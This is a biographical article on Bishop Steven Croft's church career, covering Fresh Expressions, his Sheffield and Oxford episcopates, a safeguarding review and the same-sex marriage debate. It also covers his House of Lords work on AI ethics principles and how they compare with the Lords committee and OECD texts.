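# Steven Croft: his church career and his work on artificial intelligence in the House of Lords

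## Education, parish ministry and Fresh Expressions, 1957–2009

Steven Croft (born 29 May 1957) is a retired Church of England bishop who spoke regularly on artificial intelligence in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament. He began as a parish priest, then ran a theological college, and became the first leader of Fresh Expressions, an Anglican and Methodist initiative to start new forms of church. He was Bishop of Sheffield from 2009 and Bishop of Oxford from 2016 until he retired on 31 July 2026.

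### Why a bishop votes on AI law

The Church of England is England's established church, and 26 of its bishops, known as the Lords Spiritual, sit in the Lords by virtue of their office. According to Church in Parliament's *Lords Spiritual*, they can question ministers, speak in debates, scrutinise bills, sit on committees and vote, like other members. They do not belong to a party or have a whip.

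The Church divides England into dioceses, regions made up of many parishes, and a diocesan bishop leads each one. Five bishops have a seat in the House of Lords automatically: the Archbishops of Canterbury and York and the Bishops of London, Durham and Winchester. The other 21 seats go to diocesan bishops by seniority. According to *Bishops in the House of Lords*, from the clergy directory Crockford's, a vacant seat goes to the most senior diocesan bishop without one, and the diocese that has lost its bishop goes to the bottom of the list. Croft's seat therefore did not pass to the next Bishop of Oxford. Until 18 May 2030, however, the UK Parliament's *Lords Spiritual (Women) Act 2015* gives an eligible woman priority over any man for these 21 seats.

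Croft entered the Lords in 2013, after four years in Sheffield, because of his length of service rather than any knowledge of technology. Bishops leave the Lords when they retire from their diocese, which they must do by 70, and Croft left at 69.

### Training and parish work

Croft grew up in Halifax, West Yorkshire. He said in *The Rt Revd Dr Steven Croft*, an interview with Duckles for his diocese, that he belonged to a generation whose parents stayed away from church but sent their children to Sunday school. He read classics and theology at Worcester College, Oxford, from 1976 to 1980, then trained for ordination at Cranmer Hall, a theological college in Durham. Durham University awarded him a doctorate in 1984 for a thesis on the identity of the individual in the Book of Psalms, the "I" of psalms written in the first person.

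He became a deacon in 1983 and a priest in 1984. Church Times' *Bishop of Oxford announces his retirement* (2025) lists him as a curate at St Andrew's, Enfield, in north London, until 1987. A curate is a newly ordained minister who trains under an experienced priest. He then returned to Halifax as vicar, the priest responsible for a parish, at St George's, Ovenden. It was a parish of large council estates, and his father had grown up there.

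The Diocese of Oxford's *Biography* says that the Ovenden church set up a network of community groups under Croft and grew to over 400 people, largely through adults coming to faith. It does not give a starting number or specify whether the figure means Sunday attendance or everyone in the groups, so it is hard to know how much the church grew. The diocese of Wakefield made him a mission consultant to its other parishes in 1994, while he was still vicar. In 1996 he returned to Cranmer Hall as Warden, its head, and trained Anglican and Methodist ministers for eight years.

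### Two early works

*Emmaus: The Way of Faith* came out in the year he left Ovenden. Croft wrote the course with Stephen Cottrell, John Finney, Felicity Lawson and Robert Warren to help parishes bring adults with little or no church background into the faith. The name comes from a story in Luke's Gospel in which two disciples walk with the risen Jesus but don't recognise him until they sit down to eat. The course presents conversion as a gradual process that people go through together. A church first makes contact with people outside it, then teaches enquirers the basics of Christian belief, then offers further material to those who stay.

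In *Ministry in Three Dimensions* (1999), Croft argued that the Church's three ordained roles of deacon, priest and bishop are dimensions of every ordained minister's work rather than successive ranks. The deacon's dimension (*diakonia* in Greek) is service, much of it unseen. The priest's is preaching, prayer and the sacraments. The bishop's (*episcope*) is oversight, which means watching over a community, holding it together and helping its members use their own gifts. Vicars need to exercise oversight as much as bishops do, because a vicar who does everything in person leaves nothing for the congregation to do.

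Emmaus was still a route into the parish church. Croft's next job was based on the suspicion that this route would no longer work for much of the population.

### What a fresh expression of church is

In 2002 the Church of England set up a working party under Graham Cray, then Bishop of Maidstone, to look at local experiments such as youth congregations, midweek gatherings for families, and groups meeting in schools and residential homes. Its report, *Mission-shaped Church* (2004), gave them a common name, "fresh expressions of church". *The Mission of the Triune God Shaping Congregations Today* (Croft, 2009), an address to the synod of the Church of Norway, gives the exact definition developed in follow-up work. A fresh expression is a "form of church for our changing culture", set up mainly for people who do not yet belong to a church. It must come about through listening, service, mission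 within the local culture and making disciples, and have the potential to become a mature church.

Croft also described how a fresh expression usually develops. A small group goes out from an existing church, listens to the people it hopes to reach and finds a way to serve them. Friendships form, some people come to faith, and the group only then works out how it will worship and celebrate the sacraments. The traditional method starts with an existing service and invites people to attend it.

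This was still too loose for research. *The Day of Small Things* (Lings, 2016), a study for the Anglican mission organisation Church Army, used ten indicators, the first seven of them compulsory. The group must be new, which rules out an existing congregation with an altered service. Its founders must intend it to be church in its own right, not an outreach project or a bridge back to "real church". It must also engage people who do not go to church, meet at least monthly, have a name or be looking for one, have leaders whom people inside and outside it recognise, and be welcomed by the bishop. The other three indicators concern maturity, for instance whether most members treat the group as their main church.

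Messy Church is the most common type of fresh expression. Lucy Moore and a team at St Wilfrid's, Cowplain, near Portsmouth, began the first one in 2004 because their church was reaching few local children. Once a month, after school, families came to make things on the theme of a Bible story, join in a short act of worship and eat together. Messy Church counts as a fresh expression because the families who come are its congregation and aren't expected to move on to Sunday services. It would not have counted if the team had only moved the existing Sunday family service to a weekday, or run a craft afternoon as outreach to advertise Sunday worship.

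### Croft as team leader

The archbishops named Croft as Archbishops' Missioner in May 2004. Anglican Communion News Service's *Archbishops announce new Missioner* (2004) reported that the post was new and that its main task was to lead the Fresh Expressions team, which succeeded Springboard, a project George Carey had launched in 1992 as Archbishop of Canterbury. Croft told Duckles that he "largely set everything up from scratch".

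Much of the work was persuasion. Croft travelled the country collecting and retelling stories, and the team held "vision days" that drew about a hundred people at a time. The team also created a part-time course, Mission Shaped Ministry, which ran over a year on one weekend, three Saturdays and eight evenings. By November 2009 more than 1,200 people had taken or were taking it. The Church meanwhile created a category of "pioneer ministers", whose job is to start churches rather than run existing ones, and 70 future clergy had trained or were training as pioneers. A new legal instrument, the Bishop's Mission Order, allowed a bishop to recognise a church that did not fit inside one parish, and Croft co-wrote the beginners' guide to it.

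The slogan, which Rowan Williams had coined, was a "mixed economy" of old and new churches side by side. Croft did not present the new churches as a replacement for parishes, and he told the Norwegians that he wanted to keep much of the existing church and see it grow.

Sources differ on when he left the post. Some give 2008, but the diocese and UK Parliament's *The Lord Bishop of Oxford* both give 2009, and the order of events supports the later date. He was nominated to Sheffield in 2008, but Christian Today's *Fresh Expressions leader becomes next Bishop of Sheffield* still described him as the current team leader and said his consecration was expected in the new year. He was consecrated on 25 January 2009 and started in Sheffield in May. Croft said he had spent "almost five years" in the job, which is too long for a departure in 2008.

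### What the research found

Between January 2012 and May 2016 Lings and his team examined 2,788 supposed fresh expressions in 21 dioceses, half of the Church of England, and interviewed their leaders, mostly by telephone. Only 1,109, about four in ten, qualified, so people had evidently been using the term very loosely. This is a reason for caution about larger totals, such as the 3,400 across all denominations, about 2,100 of them Anglican, that Church Times (2016) reported. Croft had told the Norwegian synod that one survey found such ventures in at least half of Anglican parishes, though he conceded that some of the claims were "aspirational". By Lings's count, fresh expressions made up 15% of the churches in an average diocese.

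The fresh expressions were small, with an average attendance of about 50, and only 9% drew more than 100. Together they had about 50,600 attenders. This was 9.8% of attendance in those dioceses, or about 6% once Lings allowed for the many that met only monthly. Children under 16 made up 38% of those present, twice the share in parish churches. All 1,109 had started between 1992 and 2014; 124 had since closed and four had left the Church of England. More than a third of the leaders were lay people with no formal authorisation and, for the most part, no training. Ordained pioneers made up 2.7% of leaders, despite the effort that had gone into creating them.

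The definition depends on who attends, and the figures for this changed considerably as the method improved. Lings sorted attenders into existing Christians, the "de-churched" (people who had stopped going to church) and the "non-churched" (people who had never gone).

| Basis of the estimate | Existing Christians | De-churched | Non-churched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' impressions, first 11 dioceses | 25% | 35% | 40% |
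| Leaders' impressions, next 10 dioceses | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Attenders' own answers, six dioceses | 59% | 20% | 21% |

Lings disowned the top row as flawed. The bottom row is the most trustworthy because it records what people said about themselves, in a companion survey of some 2,000 attenders by Claire Dalpra and John Vivian. It includes the founding teams and people who also belonged to another church, which raises the figure in the first column. Even so, only about two in five attenders came from outside the churches, a modest share for ventures that exist primarily for such people. Ordinary parishes in the same survey drew a smaller share of their attenders, 6%, from the non-churched, who are the hardest group to reach. Lings warned against relying on that comparison because some parishioners had joined many years before.

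Lings was not a neutral observer either. He had sat on the *Mission-shaped Church* working party and written booklets with Croft, and he acknowledged that his team had advocated fresh expressions for over ten years. For most churches, he relied solely on the leader's account. However, his own unit produced the later figures that cast doubt on its earlier, more favourable ones.

Croft's contribution to this growth is harder to measure. The number of fresh expressions starting each year had quadrupled since 2004, but Lings found that the rise began before *Mission-shaped Church* appeared, and so before Croft took the job. His team gave an existing movement a vocabulary, training and legal standing.

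### The case for the parish

The fullest attack came from two Anglican theologians, Andrew Davison and Alison Milbank, in *For the Parish* (2010). Their main objection is philosophical. The University of Nottingham's *Restoring 'Fresh Expressions' to the Parish as the Focus of Mission* summarises their argument that the movement tries to separate the form of Christianity from its content, as if its beliefs could be moved unchanged from parish life to a café. Davison and Milbank hold that the two are inseparable. They argue that people learn what the faith means through its practices, in a particular place and among neighbours they did not choose, so changing the practices changes what people learn.

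They also accused the movement of a "flight to segregation". They were referring to the homogeneous unit principle, an idea from American church-growth writing. Emergent Kiwi's *emerging responses to For the Parish, chapter 4* (2011) explains it as the claim that people find faith more easily if they don't have to cross a cultural boundary. If the gospel is supposed to reconcile people who would otherwise stay apart, a church for one sort of person has given up part of the gospel to win members.

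Cray, who had by then succeeded Croft as team leader, thought the book was a caricature. On form and content, Cray (2010), in *For the Parish by Andrew Davison and Alison Milbank*, replied that his working party had warned only against mistaking the customs of one period for the faith itself, for example by insisting on teaching the Bible only from the Authorised Version. On segregation, he pointed out that many parish congregations already consist of one kind of person. He argued that a group that begins with teenagers or young families is a bridgehead, and that the first Christians did not hold back their mission to the Gentiles even though it made unity harder. He also disputed Davison's claim that the average fresh expression had little or nothing to do with its parish, answering that parish churches had planted the vast majority. He added that Davison had told him he wrote his chapters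 without visiting any fresh expressions.

Lings's data support Cray on that last point, since over three-quarters of fresh expressions stay within the parish that started them. They support him less on segregation. Lings's list includes 76 churches for under-fives, 65 for young people and 63 for older people, and the bridgehead argument works only if groups like these broaden in time. No headcount could settle the question of form and content, though the finding that only 43% had ever held a communion service is relevant. Someone who thinks the sacraments make a church will find that figure damning. Lings, who thinks relationships come first and practices grow out of them, saw young churches that were still developing.

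The critics had some effect. In 2012 an Anglican and Methodist working party concluded that their points "cannot be dismissed" and called for safeguards, including a commitment to the sacraments and collaboration with the parish. Nottingham, where Milbank taught, credits *For the Parish* with this in a document written to demonstrate the influence of the university's research. Cottrell, Croft's co-author on Emmaus, called the book the most serious on Anglican mission he had read for many years. Milbank later helped to found the campaign Save the Parish. As a Church Times reviewer of her later book describes her case, the campaign objects to official talk of "inherited church" as patronising to the parishes it describes.

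## Bishop of Sheffield and Bishop of Oxford, 2009–2026

From 2009 Croft was responsible for a whole diocese, including the many parishes with no interest in fresh expressions. A diocesan bishop ordains new clergy and licenses them to their posts, has the main say in choosing the assistant bishops, and handles disciplinary complaints against priests. He can set priorities and find money for them, but he has little power to tell an established vicar how to run a church. He cannot change the Church's teaching or its services without the General Synod, the national assembly in which bishops, clergy and lay people sit as three separate houses.

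### Sheffield

When the Church presented him at Sheffield Cathedral in 2008, Croft stuck a learner driver's L-plate to the wall to show how much he had to learn. The first question from the audience was about his views on sexuality, and he kept his answer short. He described the occasion in *Together in Love and Faith* (2022), the essay in which he backed same-sex marriage in church.

Croft had reason to be cautious because the diocese had many traditional Catholics, who opposed the ordination of women, and many evangelicals, who disagreed among themselves about women's leadership. He wanted to keep them together while he changed how the diocese worked.

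He and his senior colleagues drew up a strategy for evangelism and growth. According to the Diocese of Oxford, he oversaw the release of £1 million from historic reserves for a project with young people, and developed a six-year scheme to place development workers in poorer communities. He also launched an online learning hub and a new Common Fund, which parishes pay into to cover clergy and other shared costs. The diocese gives no attendance figures to show whether any of this produced growth.

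A year after Croft arrived in Sheffield, his fellow bishops elected him to the Archbishops' Council, the Church's trustee body. In 2012 he represented the Archbishop of Canterbury at a synod of Roman Catholic bishops on evangelisation. The following year he became chair of the Church's Ministry Council, which sets policy on choosing and training clergy. He was well suited to the job because he had run a theological college. He led the development of Common Awards, a shared set of qualifications that Durham University validates for theological colleges and courses across the country. He also played a large part in Renewal and Reform, a national programme to reverse the Church's decline, partly by recruiting more clergy.

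### When he joined the Lords

UK Parliament lists Croft as a member of the House of Lords from 15 July 2013. He took the oath on 14 October, supported by the Bishops of Leicester and Wakefield (Hansard, 2013), and could not speak or vote before then. This explains why his diocese dates his entry to October.

He gave his maiden speech on 12 December, in a debate on end-of-life choices. Lord Alton of Liverpool, who spoke next, noted that Croft, "like Moses", had read from a tablet. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Sheffield makes maiden speech in debate on end of life* (2013) reproduces the exchange.

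Croft's membership of the House of Lords as Bishop of Sheffield ended on 6 July 2016, the day he legally became Bishop of Oxford. He took the oath again on 19 July. Church in Parliament's *In pictures* (2016) explains that a bishop who moves to another diocese is traditionally introduced a second time. The 19 July oath therefore marks a change of title, not a new appointment to the House.

### Oxford

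The Diocese of Oxford covers Oxfordshire, Berkshire and Buckinghamshire. It has more than 600 parishes and 800 churches, which is more church buildings than any other diocese. Its 284 schools teach over 68,000 pupils. The Bishop of Oxford oversees the whole diocese and looks after the city directly, while the area bishops of Dorchester, Buckingham and Reading each look after a part of the diocese. Croft began by touring its 29 deaneries, which are local groups of parishes, and toured them again in 2022.

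In his inauguration sermon, Croft asked the diocese to become a church of the Beatitudes, the blessings on the poor in spirit, the merciful and the peacemakers with which Jesus opens the Sermon on the Mount. This became the aim of a "more Christ-like Church", which he described as more contemplative, more compassionate and more courageous. The aim described a character and included no target, so nobody could say at the end of his ten years whether the diocese had met it. But he used it to justify particular decisions, including his first public letter on sexuality.

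Within the Church, Croft was a leading advocate of fossil fuel divestment, the selling of shares in companies that produce coal, oil and gas. In April 2021, having already served on the AI Select Committee, he became one of the 13 members of the Lords committee on the environment and climate change. He had earlier called for an "ecological conversion of every person", putting the problem in religious terms, as one that requires a change of heart as well as of policy.

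### The safeguarding complaint

Matthew Ineson, formerly a priest in the Diocese of Sheffield, says he told Croft in 2012 and 2013 that another priest, Trevor Devamanikkam, had raped him in Bradford in 1984, when Ineson was 16. He says he named Devamanikkam when he first told Croft, in a phone call. Ineson, who has waived his right to anonymity, says he also told several other senior clergy and none of them acted. He went to the police in 2015. According to the Church of England's *Trevor Devamanikkam review published* (2023), Devamanikkam faced six counts of sexual abuse when he died by suicide in June 2017, on the day he was due in court, so no court tried the allegations.

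Ineson and another survivor of abuse by clergy protested outside Croft's inauguration in Oxford on 30 September 2016. Ineson also brought a complaint against Croft under the Clergy Discipline Measure, the Church's misconduct procedure. In 2018 Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, decided to take no further action beyond ensuring that Croft had more safeguarding training. Church Times' *Several bishops ‘failed to act’ after Devamanikkam abuse was disclosed, review finds* (2023) reported that police had also investigated the complaints twice, and that neither investigation led to charges.

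The Church commissioned a review from Jane Humphreys, a former director of children's and adults' services, and published it in May 2023. She concluded that Devamanikkam had abused Ineson. Croft confirmed to her that Ineson had made a disclosure, but said he had not believed Ineson wanted him to act on it. Humphreys found that Croft "did not follow the policies and procedures in place at the time", and that he should have tried to find out whether Ineson wanted to talk further or needed support. She reached the same conclusion about two later disclosures. She also found that, because senior clergy had not helped Ineson go to the police in 2012 and 2013, nobody could put safeguards in place for other people.

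Ineson took no part in the review because the Church had refused his request for a completely independent appointment. Humphreys relied on evidence Ineson had given elsewhere, including to the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse. She was confident that she had not received all the information that could have helped her.

Croft accepted her findings and apologised to Ineson. In a letter to his clergy, published by Anglican Ink (2023), he wrote that Ineson had mentioned past abuse in passing during a pastoral phone call, and that he had not understood this as a formal disclosure. Ineson later wrote about the abuse in correspondence over an unrelated disciplinary case. Croft said his mistake was to concentrate on his own role in that case and assume that someone else was dealing with the abuse. He said he learned Devamanikkam's name only some years later, which contradicts Ineson's account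 of the call. Humphreys knew of only one document that named Devamanikkam before the police became involved, a 2015 letter to the Diocese of Leeds. This is consistent with Croft's description of the correspondence but doesn't show what Ineson said on the phone. Her finding does not depend on the name, and Croft agreed that he should have done more.

Ineson had also written to John Sentamu, then Archbishop of York, who argued that only the diocesan bishop and the diocese's safeguarding officer were responsible for safeguarding. Humphreys did not accept that this excused Sentamu, but on either view Croft had a duty to act.

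### How he changed his mind on same-sex marriage

In Sheffield Croft had called his views on sexuality "orthodox and generous". He held to the traditional teaching that sex belongs only in marriage between a man and a woman, largely because he thought the Bible required it. He then chaired the small group overseeing the Shared Conversations, regional meetings at which Anglicans who disagreed about sexuality listened to one another. He found it easy to discount one person's story of rejection by the Church as particular to that person, but no longer could after hearing many such stories.

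A conversation with a priest of about his own age affected Croft especially. The priest came to explain why he intended to marry his civil partner, and told Croft the history of their relationship. Croft compared it with his own marriage of several decades and could not see why the Church should celebrate one and restrict the other.

He was slow to say so in public. In February 2017 he took part in a bishops' report that recommended very little change, and the Synod refused to take note of it. Croft later wrote that he had been "complicit" in making the bishops look unanimous. That October he and his area bishops published *Clothe Yourselves with Love*, a letter that urged parishes to welcome LGBTQ+ people but left the Church's teaching unchanged. In 2020 they launched a chaplaincy for LGBTQ+ people.

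A 2019 debate in the House of Lords also influenced him. He was the bishop on duty when Lord Falconer, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment encouraging the Church to review its position on same-sex marriage. Croft had to answer for the Church while other peers described their own relationships and the abuse they received for speaking about them. Almost all of them criticised the Church on moral grounds. The debate convinced him that change was urgent.

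Church Times reported that Croft sent the finished essay to every bishop in November 2022, the week they met to discuss what to put to the Synod. Some people in his diocese had told him that a bishop who wanted to change doctrine ought to resign first. Croft disagreed, and said it had long irritated him when bishops revealed their views only after retiring.

### The essay and the evangelical reply

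Croft proposed that the Church bless same-sex couples in public services, let clergy follow their consciences in their own relationships, let them enter same-sex civil marriages, and remove the legal barriers to same-sex weddings in church. He also proposed protections for people who disagreed. The traditional view would remain an honourable one, no priest or parish would have to take part, and those who could not accept a bishop who supported the changes could have a different one.

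The fullest response came from Vaughan Roberts, the rector of St Ebbe's, an evangelical church in Oxford. Roberts describes himself as same-sex attracted and is celibate because he believes the traditional teaching. He and Croft had exchanged drafts. In *Together in Love and Faith?*, Roberts (2022) praised Croft's courtesy, then disagreed with most of his argument.

Croft started from experience. Jesus told his followers to judge a tree by its fruit, and Croft saw the Church's teaching causing loneliness, depression and failed marriages, while the long partnerships he knew made the couples and the people around them happier. Roberts replied that celibate friendships can have the same good qualities, so these need not come from the sexual part of a relationship. He also thought Croft made single life sound much bleaker than it is and paid too little attention to gay Christians who choose it.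 Croft mentions an evening with one such group, who feared that the Church was undermining a commitment they had made at considerable personal sacrifice.

They also disagreed about the Church's relationship to society. Croft wrote that most people now regard being gay much as they regard being left-handed, and so see the Church's rule as plain discrimination. He feared that they would stop listening to the Church on anything else. Roberts thought a gap between the Church and society was normal, and he doubted that closing this one would bring people back, since the churches full of young people tend to be traditional.

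Both men are evangelicals, so the Bible matters most. Croft argued that the few passages against same-sex acts do not settle the question. Two of the Old Testament passages concern rape and prostitution, and the prohibitions in Leviticus are among many rules that Christians no longer keep. Scholars dispute whether two Greek words in Paul's letters mean all sex between men or only exploitative kinds. Croft conceded that Romans 1 seems to refer plainly to same-sex relations in general, but argued that modern knowledge of sexual orientation justifies revising the teaching. He called the result "a modest redrawing of the boundaries" of sexual immorality.

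Roberts answered that setting Romans aside because of later knowledge nullifies the passage rather than interpreting it. He based his own case more on Genesis 2 than on the prohibitions. In that chapter a man and a woman become "one flesh", and Jesus quotes the text when he teaches about marriage. Roberts thought Jesus said nothing about homosexuality because no Jew of his time doubted that it was wrong.

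Croft also argued from precedent. In Acts 15 the apostles freed Gentile converts from most of the Jewish law, and he thought later Christians had continued in that direction when they rejected slavery and accepted women as leaders. Roberts replied that some biblical passages support those changes, whereas none supports same-sex relationships. This is a strong reply on slavery and women, but Roberts's booklet does not address Croft's best example, divorce. Jesus explicitly spoke against divorce, yet the Church of England now remarries divorced people. Croft is weakest on Genesis 2. He said it "merits further exploration" but then drew a conclusion that depends on it, which Roberts called "theology on the hoof".

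Croft and Roberts agreed that the Church would need separate bishops for the two sides if it changed its position. Roberts wanted to go further, with a new province (a separate group of dioceses) for those who favoured change. When Croft first told Roberts of his new views and said he still wanted to be pastor to all his clergy, Roberts blurted out, "but you can't pastor me!" Croft had already agreed that other bishops should carry out ordinations, confirmations and clergy reviews for St Ebbe's. In *Ministry in Three Dimensions* he had described oversight as holding a community together, but he was now prepared to give up part of his own oversight to avoid a worse split. His three area bishops did not share his view on this.

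Other evangelicals responded quickly. According to Church Times' *Conservatives in Oxford reject their Bishop's same-sex endorsement* (2022), the diocese's evangelical fellowship was "grieved" and predicted that more parishes would ask for another bishop. The national Church of England Evangelical Council (CEEC) rejected his theology but welcomed his recognition that separate oversight would be necessary. Ian Paul, an evangelical theologian, complained in Psephizo's *What is the Bishop of Oxford thinking?* that Croft had appointed no bishops who agreed with the Church's doctrine, although most of the diocese's large churches were evangelical.

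In January 2023, according to the Diocese of Oxford, the House of Bishops backed a move to bless same-sex relationships, the first of Croft's proposals. The bishops did not propose same-sex weddings. That November, Croft and 43 other bishops called for an end to the restrictions on clergy entering same-sex civil marriages. The following summer, he answered an open letter from the Alliance, a coalition of conservative groups. The Alliance replied that his letter "amplifies rather than assuages" its concerns (reprinted in Anglican Church League, *The Alliance responds to Bishop Steven Croft’s letter*, 2024).

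## Ethical principles for AI, 2017–2022

In July 2017 Croft read in *The Times* about a robot vacuum cleaner that used cameras to map its owner's living room and sent the map to its manufacturer. The manufacturer could sell the map to online retailers, who could then email the owner about lamps and cushion covers to match the furniture. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post for his diocese, Croft (2017) used the story to argue that data protection law has to keep up with technology. He thought privacy was part of a person's identity, and that people are "far more than consumers".

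Premier Christian News later reported that the article had made him worry about AI, but he was already on a House of Lords committee on the subject when he read it. The Lords set up the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June. Croft said in a synod address published by the Diocese of Oxford that he was invited to join in early 2017. Church Times reported in *Bishops identify benefits and risks of artificial intelligence* (2017) that he joined because he wanted the Church to have a voice in a debate about what it means to be human.

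Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired the 13-member House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. It received 223 written submissions and questioned 57 witnesses over 22 sessions between October and December 2017. Its report, *AI in the UK*, came out on 16 April 2018 with 74 recommendations.

### From conscious machines to loyalty cards

When Croft began reading about AI, he worried most about conscious machines. His 2017 blog post ended by asking whether people could control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans across most tasks. The inquiry changed his focus. On the day its report came out, Croft (2018) wrote in *Bishop of Oxford on Developing Artificial Intelligence in the UK* that conscious machines were probably more than a generation away, and that AI already in use now kept him awake at night.

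He told the Lords the same in a speech on 19 November 2018, which the Diocese of Oxford reproduced. His usual image of AI had changed from the Terminator robot to the supermarket loyalty card, which silently collects data that companies often sell on. He also spoke about political advertising aimed at small groups of voters, and about his former diocese of Sheffield, where the old coalfields now depended on jobs in warehouses and call centres. He expected a massive proportion of those jobs to disappear within a decade.

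The committee took a similar view. It discussed superintelligent machines and a world without work, but thought the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Croft's list of principles does not mention superintelligence, and neither does the committee's.

### The ten commandments and the five principles

Croft presented his "ten commandments of AI" on 27 February 2018 at a Westminster eForum seminar in London, after chairing a debate there on trust, ethics and cybersecurity. *Top priest shares 'The Ten Commandments of A.I.' for ethical computing* (Currier, 2018) quotes the original news report, and Christian Today printed the whole list. Seven weeks later, the committee proposed five principles as a starting point for an "AI code" that companies and public bodies could sign.

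| Croft's ten commandments, February 2018 | The committee's five principles, April 2018 |
|---|---|
| 1. AI should be "designed for all, and benefit humanity" | 1. AI should serve "the common good and benefit of humanity" |
| 2. It should follow "transparency and fairness, and be well signposted" | 2. It should follow "intelligibility and fairness" |
| 3. It should not transgress data rights and privacy | 3. It should not diminish data rights or privacy |
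| 4. It should reduce inequality of wealth, health and opportunity | Dropped |
| 5. Nobody should use it for crime, or to subvert democracy, truth or courtesy in public debate | Dropped, but see "deceive" in principle 5 |
| 6. It should mainly augment human labour and creativity, not replace them | Dropped |
| 7. Citizens have a right to enough education to flourish in a digital world | 4. Citizens have a right to education to flourish alongside AI |
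| 8. Nobody should develop or deploy it without considering the ethical consequences | Dropped |
| 9. It should never have autonomous power "to hurt or destroy" | 5. It should never have autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings" |
| 10. Governments should direct the best AI research towards humanity's most urgent problems | Dropped |

The committee preferred "intelligibility" to "transparency" partly because it concluded that full technical transparency, which lets an outsider inspect how a system works, is difficult and perhaps impossible for some kinds of AI. It thought most citizens would find an explanation of the decision that affected them more useful. An intelligible system can offer either technical transparency or this kind of explanation.

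The committee said nobody should deploy a system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. For deep neural networks, whose workings are especially hard to explain, that might mean delaying deployment. But the UK Government warned in its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) that too much emphasis on transparency could deter development.

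The word "deceive" in the committee's fifth principle keeps a little of Croft's fifth commandment. When he explained the principle in April, he wrote about covert attempts to sway public opinion and the need to guard "public truth and courtesy", which is close to his February wording. The commandment covered a campaigner who uses AI to spread lies, but the principle doesn't, because it applies only to an AI with its own power to deceive.

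Some of the other cuts matter little. A code of ethics hardly needs the eighth commandment, and Croft included the idea behind the tenth in his commentary on the common good. He wrote that it would be a tragedy if the main fruits of AI were better computer graphics and quicker takeaway pizza.

Inequality and work were bigger omissions from the ethical code. In January 2018, Croft (2018) had warned in *Artificial intelligence can do immense good — but also harm* that AI was more likely than not to increase inequality significantly unless someone intervened, and suggested universal basic income as one possible response. The committee was "not yet convinced" by basic income, but its report did ask the government to deal with social and regional inequality.

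IBM's chief executive had proposed the principle of augmenting human labour before Croft did, in January 2017, and the software company Sage proposed it that June. The committee knew of both proposals but left the principle out of its report. A principle against replacing workers would have fitted awkwardly there, because the report expected many jobs to disappear and recommended retraining.

### Who wrote the principles

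In April 2018 Croft credited the principles to the committee, which he said had "shaped" them near the end of its inquiry after listening carefully to witnesses. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018) records that Clement-Jones also presented them as the committee's work when he opened the Lords debate that November. He did not name Croft as their author.

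Croft claimed a larger part in the principles in May 2022. Speaking in the Moses Room, where the Lords hold some debates, he said it seemed the right place to mention that there had originally been ten commandments, "wisely whittled down by the committee", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)*. Clement-Jones went further in June 2026, weeks before Croft retired. He told the House that Croft had proposed the framework of five principles, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate on role of AI*.

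The two lists share too much wording for coincidence. Both include protecting the data rights of "individuals, families or communities" and the aim that citizens should flourish "mentally, emotionally and economically". The Lords ordered the report to be printed on 13 March, two weeks after Croft's talk, so the committee could have drawn on his list. But he had been on the committee for eight months by then, and some of his phrases could have come from its discussions.

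Clement-Jones chaired those discussions, so his account is good evidence, although he gave it eight years later as a compliment. Croft probably drafted the ten principles, which the committee then edited and cut to five. If so, he was their main author but did not choose the final five alone.

### Did the OECD and the G20 take them up?

Clement-Jones also said that the five principles had passed "in substance" into the AI principles of the G20 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. These amount to one example, because the G20 drew its principles from the text that the OECD had adopted a month earlier, on 22 May 2019.

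The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also has five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. These overlap with the Lords' principles on public benefit, fairness, explanation and privacy, and the OECD's separate advice to governments includes preparing people for changes in work. But the OECD does not ban giving AI autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive. It asks that AI should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", which is much weaker, so Clement-Jones was wrong to include that principle in his claim.

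The OECD text also calls for AI to augment human capabilities and reduce inequalities, the two ideas of Croft's that the Lords had cut. This similarity does not prove that the OECD worked from the list in Christian Today.

A more likely explanation is that these ideas were already common. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018) lists 27 sets of AI principles, including the Lords'. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published one of the earlier sets, the Asilomar principles, in 2017. They covered shared benefit, privacy and autonomous weapons. *From What to How* (2019), a review of AI ethics tools, describes the OECD's values as "not new" and names the Lords committee as one of ten earlier sources.

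The Lords report could still have had some effect. The OECD's list of the experts who worked on the principles includes an official from the UK's Office for AI, which had helped to answer the Lords report and so must have known it. The list includes nobody from the Lords committee, but it does include people from IBM, DeepMind and the engineering body IEEE, all of which had published their own principles or guidelines. Croft may have influenced the OECD text, but there is no direct evidence of this.

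### Three cases

Croft tested the principles on examples, which are a better guide to the principles' worth than their similarity to other lists. In one example, a computer judges a job application using data biased against the applicant, who never finds out. This breaks the second principle in two ways, because the decision is unfair and nobody has explained it.

However, applicants can't ask for an explanation if they don't know that a computer made the decision, and the five principles don't require anyone to tell them. Even if the explanation for one rejection sounds sensible, there might be a bias that shows up only across hundreds of applications. The committee recognised this problem and wanted new tools for auditing training data. Applicants' strongest protection in 2018 was the Data Protection Act, which, as the government pointed out in its response, gave people a right to know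 about automated processing and to challenge an automated decision.

Croft also imagined a call from the bank in which the customer can't tell whether the caller is a person. The committee's report opens with a similar story, in which a customer rings the bank and speaks to "Sarah", who turns out to be software. The ban on deception may not apply here, because if a bank gives its software a human name and voice, the bank is doing the deceiving and the software has no autonomous power to deceive.

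Croft discussed the call under intelligibility instead, and in November 2018 he told the Lords that people "always" need to know when they are dealing with a machine. His February list had covered this with the words "well signposted". The committee cut those words and recommended a voluntary scheme to tell consumers when AI makes significant or sensitive decisions about them. The OECD more clearly asks developers and users of AI to make people aware that they are interacting with it.

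The Ministry of Defence counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction". On that definition, a weapon that chose and killed human targets by itself, but did not understand the purpose of the battle, would be automated rather than autonomous. The principle would not cover it, even though such a weapon plainly has autonomous power to destroy in the ordinary sense.

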